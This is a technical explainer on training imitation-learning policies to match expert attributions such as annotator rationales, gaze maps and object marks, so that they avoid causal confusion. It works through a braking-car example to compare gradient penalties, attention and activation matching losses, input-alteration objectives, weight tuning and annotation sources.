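# Training policies to match expert attributions: teaching a model the right reasons as well as the right actions

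## What does it mean to train a policy on reasons as well as actions?

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns a policy, a model that maps observations to actions, from records of an expert performing a task. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) describes behaviour cloning as the foundational approach of that era. In behaviour cloning, the policy learns from pairs of observations and expert actions to predict the action from the observation. These pairs don't include the expert's reasons for acting. Explanation supervision tries to supply those reasons. The expert also marks the part of the observation that the decision rested on, or an eye tracker records where the expert looked. Training then also penalises the difference between that record and the policy's attributions, which are scores for how much each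 part of the input contributed to the output.

### The lamp on the dashboard

The usual illustration of the problem comes from *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019). Two neural networks of the same design learn to drive by behaviour cloning. Network A sees the windshield and the dashboard, which has a lamp that lights up when the driver brakes. Network B sees the same image with the dashboard masked out. Both reach a low training error, but only B drives well on the road. A has learned to brake when the lamp is on, treating an effect of braking as its cause. In the original figure, the real reason to brake is a pedestrian. *GABRIL* (Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues, 2025) uses a traffic light instead, which makes the example easier to reason about.

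The lamp is a confounder in the loose sense common in this literature, meaning a feature that correlates with the expert's action in the demonstrations but is not a reason for it. Causal confusion is the failure that results when the policy relies on the confounder instead of the cause. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes its symptom as low error on recorded data but poor performance once the policy is in control. An accurate attribution for network A would give the lamp a high score and the traffic light a score near zero, so in principle an engineer could spot the fault before letting the network drive.

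The car is a thought experiment, but de Haan and colleagues also produced the failure deliberately. They took standard control tasks and Atari games and added the expert's previous action to the observation. In the Atari games, it appeared as a small number on the screen. In Pong, the policy with this number predicted held-out expert moves better than the policy without it, but scored worse when it played. They also cite Wang and colleagues, who cloned a driver in a realistic video game with and without the car's recent trajectory as an input. The policy with the history had a better validation perplexity (0.834 against 0.989, where lower is better), but it drove only a little over half as far and needed more than twice as many interventions. These results show the symptom but not which part of the history the policy relied on.

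A cloned driving policy can learn a wrong reason for staying still from the car's own speed. *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2019) describes this "inertia problem" in a driving simulator. A car stopped at a red light in one frame is nearly always still stopped in the next, so in the recordings, low speed goes with not accelerating. The cloned car therefore stops too much and has trouble starting again. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) treats the expert's previous action as a common confounder of this kind and calls the result the copycat problem.

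### Why more of the same driving does not help

Suppose the expert brakes for a red light and the stop lasts 100 frames. The rule "brake when the light is red" fits every frame. The rule "brake when the brake lamp is on" fits 98. It fails on the frame where the foot goes down, because the lamp is still off, and on the frame where the foot lifts, because the lamp is still on. With ten times as many stops, the lamp rule is still right 98% of the time. If the camera misses the two frames where it fails, the rules agree on all the footage, and no amount of such footage can distinguish them. The difference matters on the road because the lamp stays off until the car brakes, so a car that follows the lamp rule never starts to brake.

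The same arithmetic appears in large robot policies. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, fine-tuned one such policy on recordings in which camera viewpoint A always went with instruction C, and viewpoint B with instruction D. Given instruction D from viewpoint A, the robot carried out C. It had tied the action to the viewpoint and ignored the words. Xing and colleagues also worked out how strong such a tie is when a dataset consists of two equal collections that share no viewpoints and no instructions, and in which viewpoint and instruction vary independently within each collection. Measured as normalised mutual information, which runs from 0 (no association) to 1 (each determines the other), the tie is

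4 / (H + 4)

where H adds up the variety, or entropy, of the viewpoints and of the instructions inside each collection. With one viewpoint and one instruction per collection, H is zero and the tie is perfect. It weakens as the collections become more varied. The number of episodes does not appear in the formula, which fits their observation that policies show shortcuts of this sort after training on a pool of more than a million.

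*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) raises a serious objection to this account. It argues that the lamp is not a confounder in the statistical sense, because nothing relevant is hidden from the policy. When the policy can observe every variable, the demonstrations cover every situation and the data are unlimited, behaviour cloning recovers the expert's policy. The paper instead attributes the failure to covariate shift, a gap between the situations in the recordings and those the policy creates by its own mistakes, and argues that feedback from one action to the next makes this gap worse. De Haan and colleagues also seem to have had doubts about the word "confounder", since their first preprint uses it for the lamp but the final version calls the lamp a nuisance variable.

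The objection is right about the limit of unlimited data, and it narrows the claim. In the example above, the two awkward frames per stop are the information that unlimited data would supply, and a learner would have to use them to drive its error to zero. Real training stops short of zero error, and repeating the same driving cannot change the proportion of frames in which the lamp and the light disagree. De Haan and colleagues found that their policies with the extra input either needed many more demonstrations to catch up or failed completely. Spencer and colleagues also concede that with a hidden common cause, performance would suffer even with infinite data.

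One solution is to create cases where the lamp and the expert's action disagree. If someone switches the lamp on and off by hand, the expert's foot will not respond to it. De Haan and colleagues use this idea, but their method requires either an expert who can answer queries or permission to try out candidate policies in the environment. Xing and colleagues instead propose varying the recordings so that each instruction appears from many viewpoints. Explanation supervision keeps the recordings as they are and adds a piece of information to them.

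### The remedy as a loss with two parts

Training a neural network means adjusting it to reduce a number, the loss. Explanation supervision uses a loss of the form

L = L_action + λ · L_attribution

L_action measures how far the policy's action is from the expert's, and L_attribution measures how far its attribution is from the target, an annotation of what the decision should be based on. Nearly all methods share this outline but differ in how they compute the attribution and the distance. The weight λ sets how much action error to trade for a better attribution match, and at λ = 0 the method is plain behaviour cloning.

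In the car example, the lamp rule and the light rule have almost the same L_action. The target lies on the traffic light, so only a policy that scores the lamp highly is penalized, and a modest λ can be enough to make training favor the light rule. A large λ risks producing a policy that matches the target but drives badly. Banayeeanzade and colleagues point out that a network could encode everything about where the expert looked and discard whatever else it needs to choose an action.

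### From highlighted phrases to eye tracking

The idea began in text classification. Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007), in *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, had annotators highlight the phrases in film reviews that gave reasons to see or avoid the film. For each highlighted phrase, they made a copy of the review without it and required the classifier to be less confident about the copy than about the original. With 1,600 training reviews, accuracy rose from 88.5% to 92.2%. They saw the annotations as a shortcut for the learner, which otherwise has to find out which of an example's many features account for the right answer. They also suggested that eye tracking might one day collect the rationales without any effort from the annotator.

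Ten years later, *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) applied the idea to neural networks. Its attribution is the input gradient, the derivative of the output with respect to each input feature. The loss has a "right answers" term and a "right reasons" term, which penalises large gradients on features that the annotator has marked as ones that should not matter. One of the paper's motivating cases is a medical model that Caruana and colleagues had described. The model would have been dangerous to use because it had learned that asthma lowers the risk for pneumonia patients. This pattern was real in the hospital's records because patients with asthma had received better care.

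Gaze entered imitation learning at about the same time. According to Banayeeanzade and colleagues, early methods fed the gaze to the network. AGIL (2018) ran one pathway on the raw image and another on the image multiplied by a gaze map, a heat map of where the expert looked. A 2019 method used gaze to decide which activations to drop at random. Both need gaze information when the policy runs, a drawback for a machine meant to work alone. Later methods used gaze in the training loss instead. Saran and colleagues (2021) penalised a network for ignoring regions the human attended to, and Biswas and colleagues (2024) trained driving agents on pairs of images with either the relevant or the irrelevant parts blurred. Banayeeanzade and colleagues' own method, GABRIL, trains the activations of the last convolutional layer to follow the gaze map.

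The newest work applies the two-part loss to vision-language-action models, large pretrained policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot actions. *Gaze-Regularized Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) and *GazeAct* (Pani, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) both train the model's internal attention to move closer to the gaze map, and neither uses gaze after training. Pani and colleagues present the gaze map as a guide rather than something the model should copy exactly.

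### What "ground truth" means here

The attribution target, which writers in this field often call the ground truth, is only what an expert marked or looked at, and an expert can be mistaken. Zaidan and colleagues had two annotators read the same reviews and found four phrases that one had highlighted as grounds for a positive verdict and the other had highlighted, at least in part, as grounds for a negative one. One of these began "Even with its numerous flaws, the movie all comes together". Both annotators had noticed the sentence but disagreed about what it was evidence for, and a highlight cannot record that. Zaidan and colleagues therefore wanted to model rationales as a noisy and incomplete trace of the annotator's decision, affected by limited patience, sloppiness and bias.

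Ross and colleagues used a soft penalty instead of deleting the marked features because human annotations may be imprecise. Gaze can also mark the wrong features. When a driver checks the speedometer while braking, the gaze map includes the dashboard, perhaps with the lamp beside the needle, and training on that map would reward the wrong feature. Banayeeanzade and colleagues assume in their theory that confounders do not affect the expert's gaze, but acknowledge that confounders may distract even an expert.

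### Three claims that need separate tests

When explanation supervision appears to work, the attributions may look right, the model may depend on the right features, and its actions may improve under changed conditions. These are separate claims that are easy to confuse, and much of the later evidence supports only one or two of them.

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausible explanations, which convince people, from faithful ones, which accurately reflect how the model reached its output. A plausible attribution looks right because it agrees with what a human marked as important, while a faithful one shows what the output depends on. An attribution can have either property without the other. If network A relies on the lamp, a heat map centred on the lamp is faithful but implausible, and one centred on the traffic light is plausible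 but unfaithful.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement cannot test faithfulness, since people who already understood the model would not need the explanation, and they rule out human-provided labels for a similar reason. The L_attribution term in the two-part loss measures how closely the model's attributions match a human annotation, which is plausibility, and training directly optimises that match. A close match after training therefore shows that the optimisation worked, but not that the attributions are faithful. According to Ross and colleagues, constraining the explanations should change the model's behaviour if the explanations describe that behaviour faithfully.

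To find out what the model depends on, someone has to change the input. Keep the traffic light red, switch the lamp, and see whether the action changes. Banayeeanzade and colleagues write this down as a definition. With S for the causes and T for the confounders, a policy π acting on an observation o is robust if

P(π(o) | do(S = s, T = t)) = P(π(o) | do(S = s, T = t′))

for all values s, t and t′, where "do" means that the experimenter sets the values instead of waiting for them to occur. They prove that gaze supervision yields such a policy when confounders leave the gaze unaffected and when the network's internal features can be recovered exactly from the gaze map. The second condition makes the policy a function of gaze alone, which is why the proof goes through. It also fails in practice, as they acknowledge, because a useful policy needs more information than a gaze map holds. The definition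 has a gap of its own, which they also note: a policy that always outputs the same action satisfies it. A full test therefore has to change the light as well and check that the car responds.

Better actions are the easiest of the three to measure but the hardest to interpret. Banayeeanzade and colleagues measure driving with scores and, separately, illustrate the attributions with attention maps from a left turn, in which their policy's activations fall on an oncoming bicycle. A gain in the scores could come from a policy that now uses the traffic light, or from the penalty itself, whatever the annotation contained. Ross and colleagues observe that if the annotator marks every feature as irrelevant, so that the mask holds no information, the penalty just makes the network less sensitive to its inputs, and that alone can improve generalisation.

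## How does an annotation become a training signal?

Explanation supervision requires choosing which quantity represents the policy's reasons and how to measure its distance from what the expert marked. *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* (Ross, 2018) calls this approach explanation regularisation. A very small version of the braking car example is enough to compare the methods.

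### Two features that always agree

Let x1 stand for the traffic light, with +1 for red and −1 for green, and x2 for the dashboard lamp, with +1 for on and −1 for off. The policy weights the two, adds them up and converts the sum z, the logit, into a probability p of braking:

z = w1·x1 + w2·x2

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose again that the camera missed the few frames where the two disagree. The logit is then w1 + w2 at a red light and −(w1 + w2) at a green one, so the recordings constrain only the sum of the weights, not how it is divided between them. If the sum is 4, the policy brakes at red with probability 0.98, whether the weights are (4, 0), (2, 2) or (0, 4).

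Weight decay, a standard extra term that penalises the sum of the squared weights, breaks the tie. The penalty is 8 for (2, 2) and 16 for (4, 0), so ordinary training ends at (2, 2). If the lamp then fails and stays dark at a red light, the logit is 2 − 2 = 0 and the car brakes with probability 0.50. With weights (4, 0), it would still brake with probability 0.98. No recorded frame fits (4, 0) better than (2, 2), so the preference for (4, 0) has to come from the annotation.

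### Penalising gradients on irrelevant features

Ross and colleagues represent the annotation as a mask A, where A_nd is 1 if feature d should not matter for example n and 0 otherwise. Their full loss is

L = − Σ_n Σ_k y_nk · log ŷ_nk + λ1 Σ_n Σ_d ( A_nd · ∂/∂x_nd Σ_k log ŷ_nk )² + λ2 Σ_i θ_i²

The part before λ1 is the cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, in which ŷ_nk is the probability that the model gives to class k and y_nk is 1 for the correct class. The part with λ2 is weight decay over all the model's parameters θ. The part with λ1 carries the annotation. It takes the input gradient, keeps only the features that the mask marks, squares them and adds them up. In the car example the mask marks x2, and a strong enough penalty moves the weights from (2, 2) to (4, 0). The policy then brakes with probability 0.98 whether or not the lamp works. (This assumes that the total stays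 at 4. With the weight decay left as it was, the total would drop to about 3.4 and the probability to 0.97.)

Each example has its own row in the mask, so a region can be irrelevant in one image and relevant in another. A row of zeros switches the term off for that example, which allows annotated and unannotated recordings in the same training run.

A loss could instead make the gradients large on the relevant features. Ross and colleagues decided against this for two reasons. First, the gradient on a relevant feature should often be small, because a slight change of input should barely affect a confident prediction far from the decision boundary. At a red light, the good policy with weights (4, 0) has a gradient of only 0.07 for the braking probability with respect to the light, and a loss that required large gradients would penalize the policy for its confidence. Second, the right size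 for a relevant feature's gradient isn't known in advance, whereas for an irrelevant feature it is zero everywhere.

Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2022), in *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior*, divide methods of this kind into those that penalise wrong reasons and those that reward right ones. They argue that wrong reasons are usually easier for a person to name. But the penalty covers only the features marked in the mask, so a policy trained not to use the lamp may rely on another confounder instead, such as the brake lights of the car in front. This can't happen in the two-feature car, where the light is the only other feature. A policy rewarded for using the light, on the other hand, can earn the reward while still using the lamp.

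If an expert marks what matters, an engineer can turn the annotation into a penalty mask by treating everything outside the marked region as irrelevant. This also covers confounders nobody has identified, but it assumes the annotation is complete. A driver might highlight the traffic light but not the pedestrian, and the model would then be penalized for using the pedestrian in its decision.

### Why the loss uses log probabilities

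Ross and colleagues penalise the gradient of the log probabilities, summed over the classes, because it worked best in practice. The car example shows the problem with the obvious alternative, the gradient of the probability itself. The table gives the size of three possible gradients with respect to the lamp when its weight w2 is 2.

| Quantity | Gradient for the lamp | Size at p = 0.50 | Size at p = 0.98 |
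|---|---|---|---|
| Braking probability, p | p(1 − p)·w2 | 0.50 | 0.035 |
| Log probability of braking, log p | (1 − p)·w2 | 1.00 | 0.036 |
| Sum of both logs, log p + log(1 − p) | (1 − 2p)·w2 | 0 | 1.93 |

The trained policy outputs p = 0.98. Half of its logit comes from the lamp, but the gradient of p is nearly zero because the curve that turns logits into probabilities is nearly flat there. A penalty on this gradient would be tiny despite the lamp's influence, and the network could shrink it further just by pushing p closer to 1. Using the summed log probabilities instead makes the gradient about 55 times as large and the squared penalty about 3,000 times as large.

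The middle row shows that taking the logarithm is not enough by itself. The penalty persists because the sum includes the log probability of the class that the policy rejects, which keeps changing steeply as the policy becomes more certain. Ross and colleagues also tried the log probability of the predicted class alone and found it comparable, with the sum slightly more stable. The column for p = 0.50 suggests why the difference may have been small. An unsure policy gets no penalty from the sum but a substantial one from the predicted class. Every network is unsure early in training, so a penalty on the predicted class can have much of its effect before the gradient fades.

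### Matching the whole attribution

A target can also cover every feature at once, with high values where the policy should rely on the input and low ones elsewhere. Ying, Hase and Bansal, in *VISFIS*, train models that answer questions about images, and one of their loss terms compares the human importance scores e with the model's attribution ẽ by the cosine of the angle between them:

L_align = −cos(e, ẽ) = −(e · ẽ) / (‖e‖ ‖ẽ‖)

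(The paper prints the cosine without the minus sign that a loss needs for training to bring the human and model scores closer.) The paper uses the cosine because the two sets of scores have different scales. This also answers the objection that nobody knows how large a relevant gradient should be, since only the proportions matter. If the target is (1, 0), with all importance on the light, and the attribution is the size of each gradient, the weights (2, 2) score 0.71 and the weights (4, 0) score 1. The factor p(1 − p), which made the gradient of the probability vanish, multiplies the gradients for both features and cancels out.

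A ranking loss needs even less from the target. It penalises the model only when the order of its scores differs from the human order. According to Ying and colleagues, Selvaraju and colleagues used such a loss in an earlier method called HINT, and Wu and Mooney relaxed it so that important objects merely have to score higher than unimportant ones. The relaxed version suits rough annotations, but it is easy to satisfy. A car with weights (2.1, 1.9) ranks the light above the lamp and still brakes with a probability of only 0.55 when the lamp fails. Friedrich and colleagues implement HINT with a squared difference instead,

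L_exp = (1/N) Σ_n ( expl(X_n) − M_n )²

where expl(X_n) is the attribution for example n and the mask M_n now marks the right reasons. That version depends on the scale of the attribution again.

Before any of these comparisons, the annotation and the attribution have to cover the same units. The models that Ying and colleagues use receive an image as a list of detected objects, each in a rectangular box, while two of their three datasets have annotations for pixels. They give each box the score

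s = E_in / (E_in + E_out)

where E_in is the average human importance inside the box and E_out the average outside it. A box with averages of 0.6 and 0.2 scores 0.75. Some of their loss terms need a plain division into important and unimportant, for which they set a cut-off by hand for each dataset: 0.85, 0.55 and 0.3. The same box would be unimportant under the highest cut-off and important under the others, so part of the "human" target comes from the engineer.

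### The cost of a second derivative

Training adjusts each parameter using the derivative of the loss with respect to that parameter. If the loss already contains the derivative of the output with respect to the input, training requires a derivative of a derivative, which Ying and colleagues write as ∇θ∇x f(x). In the car example, this means computing how the lamp's gradient would change if w2 changed.

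Software such as PyTorch handles this automatically. It runs backwards through the network once to obtain the input gradient, records that calculation, and then differentiates through the record. This avoids building the full table of second derivatives, but it still takes more passes through the network and more memory, which matters most for large models. These demands grow when the attribution is more elaborate. Friedrich and colleagues tested a variant of the gradient penalty that uses influence functions as attributions, and these already contain second-order derivatives. They report a huge demand for resources and had to clip the loss to stop the gradients from exploding.

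Input gradients nevertheless take far less compute than attributions that work by altering the input many times and watching the output. Ross and colleagues timed one such method, LIME, at 1.54 seconds per explanation for images of handwritten digits, against 0.000045 seconds for an input gradient. They offer the timings only as a sense of scale, but at those rates LIME would take more than 25 hours to explain every image once in a training set of 60,000 digits, and the gradient method less than three seconds. That gap makes LIME impractical for training, which needs new attributions after every update because the model has changed.

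### Fitting the encoder's activations to a gaze map

A policy can avoid the second derivative if the loss uses something that the network computes anyway on its way to an action. GABRIL, the method of Banayeeanzade and colleagues, uses the activations of the image encoder, the convolutional part of the network that turns the picture into features. For an observation o, the encoder ψ produces a stack of small maps, one per channel, each on a coarse grid. The gaze predictor φ turns this stack into a single map in four steps:

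1. It takes the absolute value of every activation, so that strongly negative responses count as much as strongly positive ones.
2. It averages over the channels, which leaves one number for each cell of the grid.
3. It applies a softmax, which converts these numbers into positive shares that add up to 1.
4. It enlarges the grid to the size of the input image.

The loss is the squared error between this map and the gaze map g, averaged over all N pairs of observation and gaze map and all M pixels:

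L_GP = (1 / NM) Σ_i ‖ φ(ψ(o_i)) − g_i ‖²

The total loss is the behaviour-cloning loss plus λ·L_GP. None of the four steps has its own parameters, so the error can only fall if the encoder changes. GRIL, an earlier method that Banayeeanzade and colleagues compare against, instead gives the network a second output that predicts gaze coordinates alongside the action.

Banayeeanzade and colleagues scale the gaze map to the range from 0 to 1, while the softmax shares add up to 1 across the whole grid, so the two can't match if the expert looked at more than one cell. For example, in a grid of four cells, ignoring the enlargement, gaze values of 1, 0.8, 0.2 and 0 add up to 2. The closest shares in squared error are 0.6, 0.4, 0 and 0, so the third cell gets no share even though the expert looked there. As published, the squared-error formula therefore favours a map that is narrower than the gaze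 itself. This may do no harm when one object decides the action, but it could matter at a junction where the driver has to watch several.

An activation map is also a less direct attribution than an input gradient. It shows where the encoder responds strongly, but later layers determine how much that response affects the action.

### Pulling attention towards the gaze

Vision-language-action models usually have an attention mechanism, which offers another ready-made quantity to train. The model cuts each camera image into patches. A query computed from the instruction is compared with a key computed from each patch, and a softmax turns the results into shares of attention:

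S = softmax( Q·Kᵀ / √d )

Here Q is the query, K holds the keys and d is the length of these vectors. Pani and colleagues take S from the last layer that combines vision and language. They convert the gaze heat map H into the same form by adding up the heat inside each patch P_j and dividing by the total heat Z:

G_j = (1/Z) Σ H(x, y), summed over the pixels (x, y) in P_j

Both G and S now add up to 1, so the mismatch of scale in the squared-error version does not arise. The loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another:

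L_attention = λ · Σ_j G_j · log( G_j / S_j )

Every term in the divergence is multiplied by G_j, so a patch with no gaze contributes nothing, however much attention it receives. Suppose the driver's gaze was divided equally between the traffic light and the car ahead. A policy with 40% of its attention on each and 20% on the dashboard lamp has a divergence of 0.22. A policy with 99% on the light, 1% on the car ahead and none on the lamp has a divergence of 1.61. The loss penalizes missing what the expert looked at more than attending to other things, since attention to the lamp raises the loss only by reducing attention to the light and the car. In the terms of Friedrich and colleagues, this rewards right reasons more than it penalizes wrong ones. The loss therefore works as a soft guide but is poorly suited to removing one particular confounder. Reversing the two distributions would penalize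 attention to the lamp, but the divergence would then be infinite wherever the gaze map is exactly zero.

### Training on altered inputs

All the losses so far act on a quantity meant to represent what the policy depends on. We can also use the annotation to alter the input, so that the loss acts directly on the output. Ying and colleagues create an image x_e by replacing everything except the important features e, and an image x_u by replacing everything except the unimportant features u. They define three objectives with these images.

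**Sufficiency** means that the model should give the correct answer y from the important features alone. The loss is the cross-entropy on the altered image x_e, L_suff = CrossEnt( f(x_e), y ). In the car example, a replaced feature takes the value 0, halfway between on and off. At a red light with the lamp hidden, the model brakes with probability 0.88 under the weights (2, 2) and 0.98 under the weights (4, 0).

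The uncertainty loss trains the model to give every answer equal probability when the important features are missing. It is the divergence between the model's output and a uniform distribution, L_unc = KL( Unif, f(x_u) ), where x_u is the input without those features. If the car sees only the lit lamp, it brakes with probability 0.88 under weights (2, 2) and 0.50 under weights (4, 0).

**Invariance** means that the model's output should not change when unimportant features appear alongside the important ones. The loss is the KL divergence between the two outputs, L_inv = KL( f(x_e), f(x_e∪u′) ), where u′ is a random selection of unimportant features. Showing the lamp as well as the light changes the first car's output from 0.88 to 0.98 and leaves the second car's at 0.98.

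All three objectives favour (4, 0), although the recordings contain no frame in which the lamp and the light disagree. Altering the images supplies the missing evidence and avoids the second derivative, because the model only has to process some extra images. Biswas and colleagues take a similar approach by training on blurred images. As Banayeeanzade and colleagues describe it, a triplet loss trains the network to represent the original image similarly to a version without the irrelevant parts and very differently from a version without the relevant ones.

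It is difficult to choose a value to replace a hidden feature. A lamp set to 0, for example, is neither on nor off, and a policy may do anything with an input it was never trained on. Ross and colleagues preferred gradients partly because altering inputs requires domain-specific rules. Ying and colleagues compared several replacements and chose to set an object's features to −1, while the earlier methods they cite shuffled features or added random noise.

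Friedrich and colleagues describe a related method, by Teso and Kersting, that adds altered copies of examples to the training data without changing the loss. It works with any kind of model. Each copy replaces the marked component with a random value, a chosen alternative, or the value from another training example of the same class. For the lamp, only the first two would help, because every other braking frame also shows a lit lamp and a swap within the class would preserve the association.

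The uncertainty objective also transfers poorly from classifiers to policies. A classifier given no evidence can reasonably assign equal probability to every answer, but a driver who can't see the road should slow down, and a steering angle has no natural uniform distribution. A policy would need a target such as a safe default action, and someone has to choose that action for each task.

Ying and colleagues combine the approaches in one objective with five weights:

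L = λ1·L_task + λ2·L_suff + λ3·L_unc + λ4·L_align + λ5·‖ẽ_u‖₁

L_task is the usual loss on the unaltered image. The last term scales the attribution to unit length, then penalizes the attribution of the unimportant features. This penalty replaces the invariance loss because it worked better in tuning runs. It is close to the penalty of Ross and colleagues, but uses absolute values instead of squares.

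### Setting the penalty's weight

Engineers usually choose a number such as λ by trying several values and keeping the one with the best accuracy on validation data, which are recordings held back from training. This method fails when the validation data share the confounder. The table shows the two-feature car under the summed-log penalty, with the weights' sum fixed at 4 and the weight decay that gives (2, 2) without the penalty.

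| λ1 | Weights (w1, w2) | Braking at red, lamp working | Braking at red, lamp failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2.00, 2.00) | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| 0.001 | (2.19, 1.81) | 0.98 | 0.59 |
| 0.01 | (3.02, 0.98) | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| 0.1 | (3.82, 0.18) | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| 1 | (3.98, 0.02) | 0.98 | 0.98 |

If the lamp works in all the validation recordings, the engineer can see only the third column, where every setting looks the same. In a real network the comparison can be misleading, because a penalty that removes a useful shortcut often lowers validation accuracy, and the engineer would then pick λ = 0.

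Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ1 until the cross-entropy and the penalty have roughly equal magnitudes, a rule that does not use validation accuracy. They reason that the penalty is then large enough to push the model away from solutions that violate the annotation, while the correct answers still influence training. In their test, accuracy on data without the confounder was also highest around this balance, and missing it by a factor of ten made little difference. With a much larger λ1, the cross-entropy became negligible and the model did no better than guessing.

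The rule does not specify when to compare the terms, which matters because cross-entropy falls a long way during training. In the car example, cross-entropy is 0.69 when the policy is undecided and 0.018 once it has reached p = 0.98. At the weights (2, 2), the penalty before multiplication by λ1 is 3.7. Balancing the penalty against the early cross-entropy gives a λ1 of about 0.19, enough for the car to brake with probability 0.98 when the lamp fails. Balancing it against the late cross-entropy gives a λ1 of about 0.005 and a braking probability of only 0.79. Ross and colleagues demonstrate the rule with a plot that refers to the initial values, and the car example supports that choice.

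A value of λ that works for one method is almost no guide to the value another needs. Ross and colleagues used 1,000 in most experiments. Banayeeanzade and colleagues searched for values and chose 10 for Atari games and 0.0001 for simulated driving, with the same loss. λ has to compensate for differences in the units of the action loss, which in their case compares discrete button presses in the games and continuous steering, throttle and brake in the car. Only the relative size of the two loss terms carries over from one task to another.

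Validation data that contains the confounder also can't reveal a mistake in the annotation. If the expert accidentally marks the traffic light as irrelevant, a strong penalty produces weights near (0, 4). The car still brakes with probability 0.98 on every validation frame with a red light, but with probability 0.02 at a red light on the road when the lamp fails.

Unlike most classifiers, a policy can act in an environment. This tests λ in situations that the recordings do not contain, provided that the confounder and the cause do not always occur together there. Pani and colleagues compared values of λ on a real robot and found that 0.001 did best, while 10 did worse than no gaze loss. Each value took 100 attempts per task.

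## How are the reasons behind an expert's action recorded?

The losses described so far all need a target, and different sources of targets record different things. An annotator who highlights a phrase is justifying a decision, while an eye tracker records only where a person looked, whether or not they could say why.

### Marks made by hand

Highlighted phrases, like those Zaidan and colleagues collected, are the most explicit kind of target, because each highlight belongs to one decision. But annotators highlight phrases to justify a decision they have already made, and they can leave out things that influenced them without their noticing.

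Liang, Thomason and Bıyık (2024), in *ViSaRL*, collected similar marks for robot images. An annotator clicks on the pixels that seem relevant to the task, and the software surrounds each click with a Gaussian, a round blob that is brightest at its centre and fades outwards. The blob has a standard deviation of 10 pixels in an image of 256 × 256. In one frame from a drawer-opening task, the marks cover the drawer handle and the end of the robot's arm. (The method feeds the resulting maps to the network as an extra input instead of penalising its attributions, but the same maps could serve as targets.)

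These marks can identify relevant objects that are not visually prominent. When Liang and colleagues applied a general model for finding salient objects to simulated robot scenes, it consistently picked out the arm, the most prominent thing in view, but missed the drawer handle and the goal. However, the annotator marks what matters for the task, which may differ from what matters for the action in a given frame. A handle is relevant throughout the task of opening a drawer, so it may get a mark even while the expert is steering the arm around an obstacle. Liang and colleagues report no measure of agreement between annotators, so it is unclear how much a map depends on who marked it.

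### Uncovering an image with a mouse

People can use a mouse to mark the details they need to see to answer a question. For the VQA-HAT dataset, introduced in *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering*, Das, Agrawal and colleagues (2016) gave people a blurred photograph and a question about it, and asked them to sharpen the helpful parts by rubbing the mouse over them. The sharpened areas make up the target. For one photograph, people uncovered the floor when asked about the type of surface, and the player and racket when asked about the game.

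Small changes to the instructions changed what the maps contained. People who were not told the answer often stopped too soon. Someone counting the players in a photograph might sharpen two of them, answer "two" and never uncover the third. When people were shown the answer along with the question, they kept going until they found the evidence for it. A third version also showed them the sharp original. Das and colleagues compared the versions by having a second group answer the questions from the partly sharpened images. This group was right 75.2% of the time with maps made without the answer, 78.7% with maps made with the answer, and 71.2% with maps made with both the answer and the original. With fully sharp images, the group was right 80.0% of the time.

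The best maps therefore contain nearly everything a person needs to answer. But the people who made them already knew the answer, so the maps show where the evidence is, not how anyone reached a conclusion. A region can also be sufficient without being necessary. If seeing the cat is enough to answer "What animal is present in the picture?", so is seeing any larger region that includes the cat. Das and colleagues consider the smallest sufficient region ill-defined in pixels, because people would probably still recognise the cat if someone blacked out random pixels.

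The payment scheme encouraged workers to uncover as little as possible, but *A Framework for Generating Artificial Datasets to Validate Absolute and Relative Position* (2025) points out that people can still unblur irrelevant regions, which adds noise. An uncovered region that is too large can also include a confounder, and the penalty then doesn't apply to it.

VQA-HAT also provides a measure of agreement between people. Das and colleagues collected three maps for each validation question, reduced them to a grid of 14 × 14 cells, ranked the cells by attention, and correlated the rankings. The average correlation was 0.623, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. An artificial map that is brightest in the centre reached 0.458 against the human maps, probably because people tend to ask about objects in the middle of a picture. Much of the agreement between annotators may therefore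 come from the layout of photographs. A model that reproduced one person's map exactly would still correlate with another person's at only about 0.62 on average.

### Objects from the program that draws the scene

If a program generates the scene, nobody has to mark the reasons by hand. The program has the position of every object, and if it also generates the question, it can list the objects that determine the answer. A driving simulator can also supply the exact pixels of the traffic light. Generated scenes are particularly good for marking wrong reasons. For example, de Haan and colleagues drew the previous action as a number on the screen of Atari games, so they know exactly which pixels contain the wrong reason.

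Such a target records the rules of the task rather than anyone's reasons. If a driver slows down because the car in front is slowing, a rule that links braking to traffic lights will still put the target on the light. The method also needs a generated scene. For ordinary recordings, *AutoFocus-IL* (Gong, Bahrani and colleagues, 2025) approximates such a target by placing a blob at the centre of each object that a vision-language model selects as important to the expert's action. It uses objects instead of gaze partly because gaze often falls on a single point, while people also use peripheral vision, which is hard to model.

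### Eye tracking during the task

Eye tracking records the expert's gaze, which serves as the training target, while the expert acts. For *Atari-HEAD* (Zhang, Walshe and colleagues, 2019), four people played 20 Atari games while a tracker sampled their gaze 1,000 times a second. The average error at the end of a session was 0.40 visual degrees, on a screen 44.6 degrees wide. *AGIL* (2018) reports a similar error of 0.44 degrees, and excludes the 5.04% of frames that lack gaze data because of blinks, off-screen looks or tracker faults. Measuring where someone looks is therefore mostly a solved problem in a laboratory with a fixed screen.

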